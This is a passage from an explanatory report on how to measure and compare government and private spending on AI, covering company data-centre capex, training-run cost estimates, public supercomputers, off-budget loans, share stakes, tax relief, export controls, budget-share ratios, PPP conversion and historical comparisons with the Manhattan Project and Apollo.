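Not all of this $720 billion to $740 billion is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and even the cloud share included ordinary cloud computing.

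Private investment and capital expenditure also overlap. If OpenAI raises $10 billion from investors and pays it to Oracle for computing, Oracle may use the money to build a data centre. Adding the two measures would then count the $10 billion twice.

Company spending also passes through stages. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion by July. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which are closer to a government's obligations than to its outlays. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, but PYMNTS Intelligence cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one big data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months.

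### The cost of one training run

Companies rarely publish the cost of training a particular model. The closest recent figures cover a whole year of computing. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts 2025 computing costs at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. About half of OpenAI's total went to research and development, and the rest to running models for its users.

OpenAI's research computing therefore cost about $8 billion that year. That total includes experiments, failed attempts and several finished models, so a single final training run almost certainly cost much less.

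Epoch AI's figures for the cost of building data centers allow a rough estimate of what a training run would cost today. Suppose a company trains a model for four months on all of Colossus 2. The servers would cost about $32 billion. If they last six years, as Alphabet expects servers to, one year's use would cost $5.4 billion. If the buildings and other infrastructure cost $15 billion and last 20 years, they add $0.75 billion a year. Four months' use of the servers and infrastructure would then cost about $2 billion.

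A training run might use much less of the site. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs. Using a tenth of Colossus 2 for the same four months would cost $0.2 billion. The range of $0.2 billion to $2 billion excludes electricity, interest, staff and the experiments before the final run, so it indicates only the rough scale of the cost.

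The price of a training run can make frontier training look more affordable for governments than it is. Many governments could afford $2 billion for a run, but far fewer would pay $47 billion for a site, and a government that wanted to rent one would have to persuade its owner to give up the capacity.

### Comparing public and private money

Stanford HAI contrasts $20.4 billion of American public contracts and grants over 12 years with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone. The public total averages $1.7 billion a year, but comparing that average with private investment in 2025 is also misleading, because both kinds of spending were much lower in the early years.

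Stanford HAI's own data allow fairer comparisons. American private investment totaled $757.3 billion from 2013 to 2025 and $471.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, the 12 years covered by the public total. Private investment grew by 160.2% in 2025, so it must have been about $110 billion in 2024, when public contracts and grants came to $5.9 billion.

| Periods compared | Public | Private | Private dollars per public dollar |
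|---|---|---|---|
| Public 2013 to 2024, private 2025 | $20.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 14 |
| Public yearly average, private 2025 | $1.7 billion | $285.9 billion | 168 |
| Both 2013 to 2024 | $20.4 billion | $471.4 billion | 23 |
| Both 2024 | $5.9 billion | $110 billion | 19 |

The most defensible ratio for the years up to 2024 is about 20 to 1. The original comparison understates the gap, and the one based on a yearly average greatly overstates it. The ratio has probably grown since. It would have been 48 to 1 in 2025 if public spending had stayed at $5.9 billion, but contract records suggest that public spending rose.

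The public and private figures measure different things, even for the same year. Public money mostly pays for research and services, while private investors buy shares in companies that may not spend the money for years.

The ratio may be reversed in China, where guidance funds may have invested about $22 billion a year in AI firms since 2015, more than the $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025. But the guidance fund figure uses a much looser definition of AI.

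The American gap is much wider for computing alone. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the fiscal 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two Energy Department laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. The five companies in the PYMNTS Intelligence count spend about that much every 12 hours. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure would have narrowed the gap, but it is only about 6% of what the four companies Fitzgerald covers plan to spend in 2026.

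### Government machines

The Energy Department owns the most powerful public machines in the United States. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in the world in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Its main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons.

Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22% of the performance of the first Colossus, then the largest company machine, which had 200,000 chips. That makes El Capitan equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 2. The share fell from 22% to 3% because the leading company site grew more than sevenfold in under two years.

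Public machines can be cheaper for their size. El Capitan had over a fifth of the performance of the first Colossus but cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of Colossus's estimated $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues suggest that public buyers often get larger discounts. Comparing spending alone would therefore understate the size of the government's machine.

Europe's largest public machine of this kind is JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its budget of €500 million includes six years of running costs. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 of the same chips and cost the government £225 million.

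| Machine | Who pays | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | US government | About 44,000 | 3% |
| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German governments | About 24,000 | 1.6% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | British government | About 5,400 | 0.4% |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | About one-third public | At least 100,000 | At least 7% |
| Solstice, United States, planned | US government and companies | About 230,000 | 15% |

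The figures for a gigafactory come from interface, a European think tank that studies technology policy. If all seven planned centres opened at the minimum size, their combined capacity would be about half that of Colossus 2 today.

In October 2025, the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. Companies would help pay for it and share its use, so counting its full cost as public spending would overstate the government's investment.

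India mostly pays for access instead of buying machines. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, a little under half of it for computing. By late 2025 companies had offered more than 38,000 chips through the programme, and the government was paying up to 40% of users' bills. The chips are of many types and spread across many places, so they can't be compared with a single cluster. The companies own them, so almost none of the capacity this money supports would count as public in ownership data.

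Slow budgets make it harder for governments to keep up. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose a government funds a machine equal to the current leader and takes three years to build it. If the trend continued, the leading site would have about 35 times the machine's capacity by the time it opened.

Company-owned machines may also be far behind the leader. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2, about the same as a minimum-size European gigafactory.

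### Why ownership differs from use and funding

Much of the world's AI computing is for rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the computing they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic also uses the first Colossus data center, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI.

Governments can also rent chips. An agency that rented 10,000 chips for a year at $3 an hour each would pay about $263 million and could use almost twice as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Those chips would appear as private in the ownership data, as do the company computers that run commercial models for Pentagon staff.

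Epoch AI has started to measure who uses AI chips as well as who owns them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading AI developers, but not for governments. A public machine isn't necessarily available for frontier AI, since scientists and weapons designers may already use most of its time.

Ownership figures can also understate public funding. Pilz and colleagues classified a company project as mixed only if a government provided more than 25% of its funding. A company's $10 billion data centre with a $2 billion state grant would therefore count as private.

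Tax breaks are even easier to miss. Epoch AI researched the planned Goodnight data centre using a tax abatement agreement, in which a public authority agrees to charge less tax. But Epoch AI's cost model uses the same price per gigawatt everywhere, so it can't show how much such an agreement saves the owner or costs the public.

Governments sometimes support computing projects that they don't own. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or help to arrange. Sales for these projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of them. Counting them as public would greatly overstate what governments own, while counting them as purely private would leave out government help.

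## Loans, shares and orders that budgets record poorly

A government can steer private AI investment while recording little or no spending. It can lend money, guarantee other people's loans, buy shares, grant tax breaks, promise to buy a product, or provide cheap land and power. This is called off-budget support, meaning state help that ordinary spending totals omit or understate. Most of it appears somewhere in public accounts, but often at a small fraction of its size. Governments can also use the law to pressure AI companies, at almost no cost.

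### Loans and guarantees

If the US government gives a company $1 billion, the budget records $1 billion of spending, but if it lends the money, the budget records only what the loan is expected to cost the government, known as the credit subsidy. The White House (2026) explains in its guide to budget concepts that this is the present value of what the government expects to pay out, minus what it expects to get back. Agencies discount future payments at the interest rates on Treasury debt.

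Suppose an agency lends $1 billion to a chip maker and expects repayments worth $900 million today, after allowing for defaults. The subsidy is $100 million, or 10% of the loan, and Congress has to provide only that amount. The agency borrows the other $900 million from the Treasury through a financing account outside the budget totals. If the chip maker's finances worsen and expected repayments fall to $700 million, the agency records another $200 million of cost. A permanent law supplies that money, so Congress doesn't vote on it.

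A guarantee can look even cheaper in the budget. If the government guarantees a $1 billion bank loan, expects to pay $40 million for defaults and charges $40 million in fees, the budget records no cost. Yet the borrower gets a lower interest rate, and the government could lose most of the $1 billion. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI computing, then said the company wasn't seeking one.

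Expected losses also leave out the price of risk. Borrowers tend to default when the whole economy is doing badly, and private lenders charge extra for that. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* puts the cost of the $226 billion in loans and guarantees the government plans for businesses in fiscal 2027 at $0.2 billion under the budget rules and $19.0 billion at market prices. The market-price estimate ranges from $15.4 billion to $22.5 billion under CBO's alternative assumptions about how much investors would charge for the risk.

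### The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital

The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in 2022, lends to companies in industries that matter for defence. Its first offering was $984 million in loans of $10 million to $150 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding* reports that the office now has over $210 billion of lending authority and is mainly considering loans of $1 billion to $5 billion.

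Most of that lending authority comes from the 2025 reconciliation law, which allowed up to $200 billion of loans but provided only $1.5 billion for credit subsidies. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for another $20 billion of mandatory funding, plus $216 million through ordinary appropriations. The Department of War's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Program* (2026) assumes a subsidy rate of 10%, so the $20 billion would support about $200 billion of loans.

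That subsidy rate may be too low. According to the same document, many borrowers will probably be growing companies that need subsidy rates above 10%, partly because the office doesn't want to charge them much cash interest. At 20%, the $20 billion would support only $100 billion of loans.

The $20 billion is part of the stalled reconciliation request. Without new subsidy money, the office can't use most of its lending authority. At the 10% subsidy rate, the $1.7 billion in its 2025 and 2026 budgets would support about $17 billion of loans.

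Actual lending is much smaller still. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) put the office's direct and conditional financing at $1.25 billion in May. Bennet's *Office of Strategic Capital Commits Up to $820M Loan* (2026) reports that the office offered up to $820 million in July to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama drone maker. Setty's *DOD Inks $925M In Loans For US Defense Manufacturing* (2026) reports another $925 million of conditional commitments in November for battery materials, semiconductors, radar and drones.

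Together these come to about $3 billion, or 1.5% of the $200 billion. Conditional commitments can still fall through if the borrower fails financial, legal or technical checks. The financing account is also useful, although the budget totals exclude it. OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account* shows that the White House budget office raised the account's borrowing authority by $820 million, to $4.13 billion. The increase matches the drone maker's loan, so it was probably meant to fund that loan.

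| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loans allowed by the 2025 law | $200 billion |
| Subsidy requested for fiscal 2027 | $20.2 billion |
| Borrowing authority in the financing account | $4.13 billion |
| Loans and conditional commitments reported in 2026 | About $3 billion |
| Subsidy available in fiscal 2026 | $1.4 billion |

Very little of this is for frontier AI. The office can lend in more than 30 fields of technology, and its priorities for 2027 are shipbuilding, critical minerals and drones. A new programme that lends to investment funds is only for critical minerals, but it shows how a small recorded cost can support much more lending. According to Mintz's *Office of Strategic Capital Opens Application Window* (2026), a fund can generally borrow up to 125% of its private capital. A fund with $800 million could therefore borrow $1 billion and lend $1.8 billion. At a 10% subsidy rate, the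 budget would record $100 million for the loan to the fund.

### When buying shares counts as spending

American budget rules treat shares differently from loans. OMB's *Section 113—Investment Transactions* (2023) tells agencies to record the full purchase price of shares as an outlay in the year they buy them. A rise in the shares' value doesn't affect the budget until the agency sells them and records the proceeds as a receipt. An appropriation of $100 million therefore buys $100 million of shares but supports $1 billion of loans at a 10% subsidy rate.

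This gives agencies a reason to lend even when shares would suit the purpose better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* finds that the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests mainly abroad, has bought fewer shares each year since 2022 as its budget has tightened. The think tank proposes charging new programmes 85% of the price of the shares they buy, falling to as little as 65% if their investments do well. A budget of $100 million would then buy $118 million to $154 million of shares. The reform would make budgets more realistic, but it would also give an agency with weak investments a reason to assess them optimistically.

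Under the European Commission's guidance on national accounts, a share purchase counts as a financial transaction rather than spending if the government acts as a private shareholder would. If the government gets nothing of equal value in return, the payment is a transfer and adds to the deficit. Two countries could therefore buy identical stakes in an AI company and report very different amounts of spending.

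### The American stake in Intel

The largest recent American case is the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. But *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing court documents, that Intel had already won that money as grants.

Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel received $5.7 billion when the deal closed, and that the government dropped the construction and production milestones attached to that money. The other $3.2 billion depends on Intel's work for a programme that makes chips for the government. Intel hands over more shares as those payments arrive.

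Adding the shares to the earlier grants would count some money twice. The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion, of which Intel had received $2.2 billion before the deal. The $5.7 billion paid at closing was the rest of that award. The award and the share purchase add up to $16.8 billion, but the government committed only $11.1 billion.

The deal probably reduced the subsidy to Intel. The company would originally have kept the money without giving up any shares, provided it met its milestones. Under the new terms, it issued or set aside shares worth about $10.7 billion at that day's market price. Intel got the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, but its other shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. One of them has sued, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

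The government's stake in Intel was worth $42 billion by July 2026, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026), but no budget document showed the increase. That value covers all 433.3 million shares. Intel had delivered about 299 million of them by late September, which would be worth $29 billion at the July price. Neither figure measures AI spending, because Intel makes processors for every kind of computer and the gain came from the stock market.

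Roytburg counts 30 deals by the Trump administration worth $26.7 billion, including some that are closer to draft terms than signed agreements. No official list exists. The Commerce Department has 17 of the deals, the Pentagon seven, the Development Finance Corporation six and the Energy Department two. Those add up to 32, presumably because some deals involve two agencies. Most of the companies Roytburg names work in minerals, steel or quantum computing, so the total is a poor measure of AI investment.

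The proposed National Security Investment Fund would be harder to track. The Pentagon requested $1 billion to start it, in the same stalled reconciliation request as the loan money, and listed AI hardware among the things it could buy. After that, the fund would use its returns and money raised from government assets, so Congress might never vote on its later purchases. If it bought $1 billion of shares, sold them for $1.5 billion and reinvested everything, it would have made $2.5 billion of investments but only $1 billion of net outlays.

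### Gulf state funds

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates finance AI mainly through state investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which the crown prince launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. In Abu Dhabi, the state fund Mubadala and the technology company G42 founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the four initial investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

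These purchases don't appear as spending in the Saudi state budget or the Emirati federal budget, because the funds invest on their own account. Announced deal values don't show how much the state invested either. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock and several partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion. That figure includes the company's debt and the other buyers' money, so the Emirati state's share must be much smaller. The cash MGX put in would be a better measure.

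Like Chinese guidance funds, MGX provides little subsidy if it pays the market price for the shares it buys. But Gulf money helps pay for frontier training, and most of it goes to American companies. The $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025 therefore probably includes some money from foreign governments.

### Tax relief

The 2025 reconciliation law lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Without this rule, they would spread the deduction for computers over six tax years. Congress's tax committee staff estimated that the change would cost $363 billion over ten years across all industries. Like other tax relief, it appears as lost revenue, so a search of spending records would miss it.

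The revenue lost in any one year can greatly overstate the benefit to the company, because the company pays more tax later. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of AI servers and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the full price immediately saves it $2.1 billion in the first year, compared with $0.42 billion under the normal schedule. The government collects the $1.68 billion difference over the next five years. At an interest rate of 5%, the delay is worth about $170 million to the company, or 1.7% of the price of the servers.

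Four companies planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. If half of that is American equipment that qualifies, the government would collect about $61 billion less in the first year than under the normal schedule, but the lasting benefit to the companies would be only $6 billion, or over $9 billion at an interest rate of 8%. This rough estimate assumes that the companies have enough taxable profit to use the deductions, and it includes some equipment that isn't for AI.

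State sales-tax exemptions can be worth more than the federal write-off because the states never get the money back. Many American states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal 2023, according to its legislative auditors. Epoch AI prices the servers and networks in a one-gigawatt data centre at $26 billion. An exemption from a 6% sales tax on them would save the owner $1.6 billion, compared with about $0.4 billion from the federal write-off. The owner would save again each time it replaced its chips.

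Some economists object to calling such exemptions subsidies, because they think a sales tax should apply only to what consumers buy. Estimates of lost revenue also tend to assume that the company would have built in the same state anyway. If it would have built elsewhere without the exemption, the state didn't lose that tax. This matters less for a national total, since most of the data centres would probably still be in the United States.

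### Purchase promises, land and power

A government can also encourage investment by promising to buy. A firm order is easy to count because the agency records an obligation for the full price, but a price guarantee is harder to count. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths used in magnets, including those in drone motors, and guaranteed it a minimum price well above the market rate. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, a critical commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats this as one of several cases where the government became both shareholder and customer.

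The guaranteed price is $110 a kilogram for ten years. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon owes $50 million a year for every 1,000 tonnes, but it owes nothing if the price rises above $110, so a single estimate of the cost could be far off. The company may benefit even if the Pentagon never pays, because a guaranteed income makes it easier to borrow. The Pentagon's 2027 request included $23.6 billion for purchase commitments, loans and similar incentives, covering microelectronics as well as missiles and batteries, but this was also mandatory money.

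In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres and power plants. If a developer pays less than the market rent for a site, the difference is a subsidy that won't appear as spending in the budget.

A data centre that uses one gigawatt all year saves $88 million for each cent cut from the price of a kilowatt-hour. If a public utility gives the discount, taxpayers or its other customers pay for it. The federal government also lends money for power supply. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor will supply power to match what Microsoft's data centres use. The department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) puts the loan office's available authority at more than $250 billion, for energy projects of many kinds.

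Permits may be the cheapest form of government help. Servers like those in Colossus 2 cost about $5.4 billion for each year of their working life. If they sat unused for six months while the owner waited for a power connection, the delay would waste about $2.7 billion. Approving the connection sooner could save the company most of that at almost no public cost.

### Influence through law and purchasing terms

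Export controls can move large sums while the government pays only the officials who enforce them. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. Controls also affect the Gulf funds, which can't build leading data centres without American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

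A government can influence a company without a formal rule. The American government has no large stake in Nvidia. Yet Kasanmascheff reports that when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, it said senior American officials had reassured its board that his return posed no national security risk.

The Pentagon has also put pressure on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

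Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One of them, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, sends such challenges straight to a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). That court refused in April to suspend the supply-chain risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By then a judge in San Francisco had blocked the wider government ban. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic couldn't get Pentagon contracts and defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep using it.

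Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seems unresolved. In May two of the three appeals judges seemed doubtful about the company's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August the company won a ruling against the Pentagon in the other case. Axios expected the government to appeal and noted that the Washington case was still open. The Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a risk in early September, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database.

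Anthropic's direct loss was modest. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about 3% of what the company spent on computing that year. It could lose much more in sales to defence contractors, and other AI companies may accept the Pentagon's terms to avoid the same treatment. Cancelling the agreement would appear in the budget as a small cut in AI spending, even though the government was using more power over the industry.

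| Instrument | What the budget shows | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Expected loss, using Treasury interest rates | Amount lent, and its cost at market prices |
| Loan guarantee | Expected default payments minus fees | Amount guaranteed, and the borrower's saving on interest |
| Share purchase, United States | Full price as spending, with gains recorded only on sale | Price paid compared with market value, and the value of shares held |
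| Share purchase by a Gulf state fund | Usually nothing | The fund's own cash in each deal |
| Fast write-off for equipment | Lost revenue that later taxes mostly repay | Value of the delay |
| Sales tax exemption | Lost revenue, often only in a separate report | Tax given up on AI equipment |
| Price guarantee | Payments when they fall due | Range of payments at different market prices |
| Cheap land or power | Often nothing | Market price minus the price charged |
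| Faster permits | Officials' pay | Value of the time saved |
| Export controls and purchasing bans | Officials' pay, and sometimes lower spending | Sales that companies lose or gain |

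## What a share of the budget or of national income shows

AI can take up a large share of a government's budget because the government spends heavily on AI, or because it spends little on everything else. A simple formula separates the two. Let A be government spending on AI, G all government spending, and Y national income, measured here by GDP:

A/Y = (A/G) × (G/Y)

A/G is AI's share of the budget, and G/Y is the size of the government relative to the economy. Suppose two countries each spend 0.1% of national income on AI. If government spending equals a quarter of the economy in one and half in the other, AI takes 0.4% of the first country's budget and 0.2% of the second's. The two countries are making the same effort, but a ranking by budget share would put the one with the smaller government ahead.

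Real differences in G/Y are about that large. The IMF (2026) publishes the ratios in its April *Fiscal Monitor*. The last column below shows what AI's share of the budget would be if every country spent 0.1% of GDP on it. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, not an estimate.

| Country | Government spending in 2026, share of GDP | AI's budget share at 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| France | 57.4% | 0.17% |
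| United States | 37.9% | 0.26% |
| China | 32.8% | 0.30% |
| Saudi Arabia | 26.7% | 0.37% |

At the same level of effort, Saudi Arabia would seem more than twice as committed to AI as France.

AI's share of the budget can also change because total government spending changes. American government spending rose from 35.8% of GDP in 2019 to 44.7% in 2020 because of the pandemic, so AI spending that stayed constant as a share of GDP would have fallen by a fifth as a share of the budget. The IMF expects Saudi government spending to fall from 29.0% of GDP in 2025 to 26.7% in 2026, which would raise AI's share of the budget even if AI spending did not increase.

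GDP isn't a perfectly steady denominator either. Ireland had to revise its national accounts for 2015 because multinational companies had restructured and moved there, raising its GDP to a new level. An Irish spending programme with an unchanged budget therefore shrank as a share of GDP.

The numerator and denominator also have to cover the same level of government. The ratio for the United States includes states and cities, while nearly all the American AI figures are federal. The Pentagon requested $48.9 billion for AI, excluding drones. If Congress had granted it and the Pentagon had spent it in one year, it would have been 0.15% of national income, 0.4% of all government spending and 0.7% of federal spending, with GDP at about $32 trillion and federal spending at about 23% of GDP. The IMF warns that its data for emerging economies often cover only the central government.

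The April ratios are slightly out of date. Folha de Pernambuco's *Maiores economias do mundo terão maior déficit nas contas do governo* (2026) reports that the fund's October forecast put the American deficit at 8.5% of GDP, about one point more than the April figures imply. If higher spending explained the whole difference, the American ratio would be near 39%, which would barely change the table.

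When only one of the shares is known, the formula can be used to estimate the other. For example, South Korea's proposed AI budget for 2027 is about 2% of government spending, which the IMF expects to be 24.4% of GDP. Multiplying the two puts the AI budget at about 0.5% of GDP. That is a lot for a single technology, but the total includes everything that Korean ministries label as AI.

### How large is China's government?

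China's ratio is the hardest of the four to determine because much of its public sector activity falls outside the ordinary budget. BBVA Research's *Decoding China’s Multi-Layered Fiscal Budget* (2025) describes several separate budgets. The general public budget pays for ordinary government services, and the state capital budget covers the government's dealings with the companies it owns. There are also budgets for government-managed funds and social security.

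The 32.8% figure combines these budgets with some off-budget local government spending. It still leaves out a lot of infrastructure that local governments finance through land sales and local government financing vehicles, which are companies they set up to borrow and build for them.

The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) provides figures for estimating how much difference this makes. It projects Chinese government spending in 2026 at 33.9% of GDP, with a deficit of 8.7%. A broader deficit, which includes government guidance funds and the financing vehicles, is 14.2%. If the extra 5.5 points are all spending, Chinese government spending comes to about 39% of GDP. The true figure could be higher, since the vehicles also spend money they earn, or lower if some budget money passes through them and gets counted twice.

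The official budgets include some of the profits that state-owned companies hand over to the state, but not what those companies invest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they invested another 10% of GDP.

| What counts as China's government | Share of GDP | AI's budget share at 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| April projection | 32.8% | 0.30% |
| February projection | 33.9% | 0.29% |
| With guidance funds and financing vehicles | About 39% | 0.25% |
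| With an invented 10% for state companies | About 49% | 0.20% |

Relative to national income, China's government is smaller than the American one by the narrowest measure and slightly larger when the measure includes government funds and financing vehicles. Adding state companies would bring its size closer to that of France's government.

The last column is misleading, though, because it widens G without changing A. If G includes guidance funds, A should include their AI investments. Under a loose definition of AI, the funds may have invested roughly $22 billion a year in AI firms since 2015, or about 0.1% of China's current GDP. Adding that to the assumed 0.1% would double A, so the budget share would rise to 0.5% instead of falling to 0.25%. A wider definition of government therefore probably makes AI look like a bigger priority for China.

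How much bigger is unclear. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2025) cites an IMF estimate that guidance funds could amount to nearly 2% of GDP in 2025. Beraja and colleagues found that 23% of such funds' investment went to AI firms. Together these would imply investment in AI firms of almost 0.5% of GDP a year, over four times the average since 2015. Both figures include share purchases in full, so neither is a good measure of AI spending.

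AI's share of a budget can also rise because the budget shrinks. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026), from a body that monitors East Asian economies, describes local governments losing revenue from land sales while having to repay off-budget debt. Land-sale revenue fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025, according to the IMF. If a city cuts road building but spends the same amount on computing vouchers, AI's share of its budget rises without any new support for AI.

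### Purchasing power parity

Comparing spending between countries requires a conversion rate. The market exchange rate is the price at which banks trade currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a rate based on what the same goods cost in each country. If a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 350 yuan in China, the PPP rate is 3.5 yuan to the dollar, even if the market rate is 7.

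Converting at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of market exchange rates can change an estimate a great deal. The CSIS estimate of Chinese industrial policy spending, for example, is nearly two-thirds higher at PPP. Neither rate is right for everything a government buys.

Suppose an army spends 700 million yuan on soldiers' pay and another 700 million on imported AI chips, using the two invented rates above.

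| | Market rate | PPP rate | Suitable rate for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' pay | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Imported chips | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total | $200 million | $400 million | $300 million |

PPP suits soldiers' pay because soldiers live at local prices, so the army can hire them for local wages. Converting their pay at the market rate would make a large army look small. But the army has to pay the foreign chip maker in dollars. At $30,000 a chip, it can buy about 3,300 chips, not the 6,700 that the PPP figure would suggest. Export controls can widen the gap by forcing buyers to pay more than the normal price or go without.

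Most AI spending falls somewhere between these two. Data labelling, buildings and electricity have local prices, while leading chips mostly don't. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If a centre in a country with low prices had the same costs at market exchange rates, a PPP rate that doubled all of them would give a value of $76 billion. Doubling only the $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities gives $50 billion, which is a much better guide to what the country got.

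The ratios partly avoid this problem because a country's AI spending and its GDP are in the same currency, so the exchange rate cancels out. But $10 billion of chips is 0.03% of American GDP and 1% of a $1 trillion economy, which is somewhat smaller than Saudi Arabia's. A training run costs no less in a small country, so a small country can spend a very large share of its income on AI and still be far behind the frontier.

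### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People often judge how serious a government is about a technology by comparing its spending with that on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the costs of both, and of the energy research that the United States funded after the 1973 oil crisis.

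| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942 to 1946 | 1960 to 1973 | 1974 to 2008 |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal spending at peak | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP at peak | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Main customer | Government | Government | Private companies |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of the federal budget because total federal spending was smaller relative to GDP. Dividing the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP by its 1.0% of the budget implies that federal spending was about 40% of GDP at the project's peak. The same calculation for Apollo gives 18%. The difference reflects wartime spending. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) finds that defence took more than 40%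 of GDP in both 1943 and 1944.

The calculation also casts doubt on the Congressional Research Service's claim that the Manhattan Project's funding peaked in 1946, when the war was over and federal spending had dropped. A ratio of around 40% fits 1944 or 1945 better.

The amount needed to match these programmes today depends on whether one uses their share of GDP or of federal spending. Apollo's 0.4% of GDP would be about $130 billion a year, while its 2.2% of federal spending would be about $160 billion. The Manhattan Project's 1.0% of federal spending would be about $75 billion. The $102.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for drones and AI falls between the Manhattan Project and Apollo figures, but part of it was meant to be spent over several years.

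Even Apollo's share of federal spending would be harder to match now. Congressional Research Service's *President’s FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) notes that discretionary spending has shrunk as a share of the total while mandatory spending has grown. Discretionary spending was about two-thirds of federal spending in 1966 and is about a quarter today. At its peak, Apollo took about 3% of the discretionary budget. A program with the same share of total federal spending would take almost 9% of the discretionary budget today.

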